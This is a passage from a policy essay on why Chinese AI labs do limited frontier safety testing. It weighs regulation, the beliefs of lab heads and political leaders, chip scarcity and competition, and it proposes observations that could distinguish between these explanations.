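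If he is right, labs do only what the law requires, and companies can influence what it requires. Chinese officials drafted a rule requiring accurate answers from AI systems, then relaxed it after companies explained that they couldn't guarantee accuracy, according to The Cognitive Revolution. That was probably sensible, since no developer can rule out every mistake. But a requirement to prove that a model can't help with a weapon would be similarly hard to meet, and companies could make the same objection.

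Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more positive, writing in Graylin and colleagues that Chinese thinking on safety has matured considerably since 2025. He describes a network in which institutes in Beijing define the risks and the Shanghai AI Lab builds tools to test for them, treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai lab can legally demand pre-release access to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, or that its findings automatically affect approval.

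Triolo describes institutions that are becoming able to test frontier models. This is compatible with Graylin's description of companies that do little unless someone makes them, because more testing tools alone won't change what those companies do.

By the autumn, however, Graylin's conclusion was too sweeping. Zhipu delayed the GLM-5.3 weights a month after the conference, and Moonshot announced its removal of hacking data in October. Neither company was merely complying with an existing rule. Senior managers at a large Chinese technology company also told a group including Labenz, emphatically, that they cared about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but they could say this without changing anything they did. Graylin's criticism holds up best for biology and loss of control, where there is no Chinese example comparable to Moonshot's published hacking test.

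### Whether scarce computing power limits testing

Several Chinese participants told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe. They said a lab with fewer chips has less capacity for testing and is more likely to cut corners. Practitioners put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers have to spend time adapting models to Huawei's chips. The labs also want more chips for commercial reasons, so they would have a motive to make this argument even if it were false.

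The argument that a limited supply of chips constrains safety testing is strongest for agents. Testing whether an agent can break into a company's network may take hundreds of steps and many repetitions, and the model has to run at every step. A lab with a fixed number of chips may have to choose between running such a test, training its next model and serving customers.

But DeepSeek can run far more agents than a safety test would need. One unit of its training platform runs about three million sandboxes a day. A test with 1,000 tasks, each repeated ten times, would need 10,000 sandboxes, or about 0.3% of that. Sandboxes are only part of what a test requires, and long attacks use more resources than ordinary programming tasks, but even a test ten times as large would be a small part of the platform's daily work. Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model without free computing from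 DeepSeek.

Many of the safety measures that Chinese labs lack need hardly any chips. A lab can question a model about dangerous biology with little computing power, and a trial of how much a model helps people mainly needs volunteers and experts. A safety framework needs staff time and a decision by the company's leaders. The American labs have far more computing power but haven't run such trials on their flagship models either, so more chips would not automatically lead to better tests.

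Scarcity could have a larger effect by limiting leaders' attention and staff. Kleindienst and colleagues found that a company's leader explained much less of its profitability when money became scarce during the global financial crisis. In China, that share fell by 13.15 percentage points at companies with few resources and by 7.09 at those with more. A shortage of chips differs from a shortage of money, but it could similarly leave a worried founder with fewer engineers to move from urgent work to safety. The chip shortage therefore partly excuses limited testing of agents, but not the lack of published safety frameworks.

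### From company heads to political leaders

Regulation still depends on someone believing in a risk. Someone has to decide that the test covers biological weapons, set the passing score, and refuse approval to a popular company that fails. When the state does this, the beliefs that matter are those of political leaders and the officials who carry out their wishes.

Xi Jinping's warning about loss of control could therefore have more effect than a similar speech by a founder. So far, the effect on labs has been small. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu wrote that China still places only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. In 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues found that CnAISDA, the association that had followed by October 2025, served mainly to represent China abroad. They concluded that frontier safety ranked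 below development and economic growth in Chinese policy.

The officials between Xi and the labs want to avoid a safety scandal, but according to Labenz they also impress their superiors when companies in their area succeed. Kristy Loke writes in Graylin and colleagues that the State Council has told regulators to regulate lightly, with prompt, narrow prohibitions that don't discourage well-meant innovation. An official who acted on worries about an unproven danger in a local company's best model would be going against the incentive to help local companies succeed and much of the State Council's guidance.

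Labs may be more likely to all withhold a dangerous open model if the state decides for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of four lab heads independently has a 60% chance of being worried enough to withhold the model. The chance that all four withhold it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If one political leader with the same 60% chance of being worried decides for all four labs, the chance that none releases it is 60%.

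The state does worse when one concerned person is enough to catch a danger. If any worried lab head would discover a new danger and warn the others, the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 97%, but it is still 60% if one political leader decides what every lab looks for. A country would therefore do best to set binding limits on release while giving labs the freedom and incentive to investigate risks that officials have overlooked. In practice, lab heads influence one another and officials listen to scientists, so the real difference would be smaller.

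Central control also makes labs more likely to make the same mistakes. If the Chinese government underestimates the risk of losing control of AI, every lab that relies on official guidance may neglect it. In the United States, one lab can ignore a danger that a competitor takes seriously. The competitor's work doesn't protect anyone from the careless lab, but it at least produces evidence about the danger.

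### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes predictions that researchers could check over the next year or two:

- China could adopt a binding rule that requires tests for help with weapons or for loss of control. If DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all began such tests soon afterwards, having shown no sign of them before, the rule would be the most plausible cause. If one of them went much further than the rule required, its leader's beliefs would become a better explanation for the extra work.
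- A lab could get a new head while the rules and its finances stayed much the same. A clear change in testing or releases would then be strong evidence that leaders matter.
- A lab could keep a flagship model off the market altogether while a rival sold a similar one. Competition would predict the opposite, and without an official order, conviction would be the likeliest reason.
- Huawei's Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 chips, is due in the last quarter of 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues. If labs that gain access to more chips expand their safety tests and similar labs without them don't, scarcity was a real obstacle.
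- Labenz expects much of the gap in safeguards to close once Chinese labs face the problems that American labs had in July 2026, which he thought would take about nine months. If Chinese models reach that level in spring 2027 and their safeguards remain weak, distance from the frontier will be a poor excuse.
- Mistral could publish a safety framework now that the Commission can enforce European rules. That would suggest its earlier failure had more to do with missing enforcement than with Mensch's opinions.

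If Beijing begins requiring labs to test their models for weapons risks in the same months that Chinese models catch up and new chips arrive, regulation, belief and competition will all predict more testing. Researchers would then need to know when each lab began its work on testing, because a lab that started before officials had drafted or privately discussed the rule could not have been responding to it.
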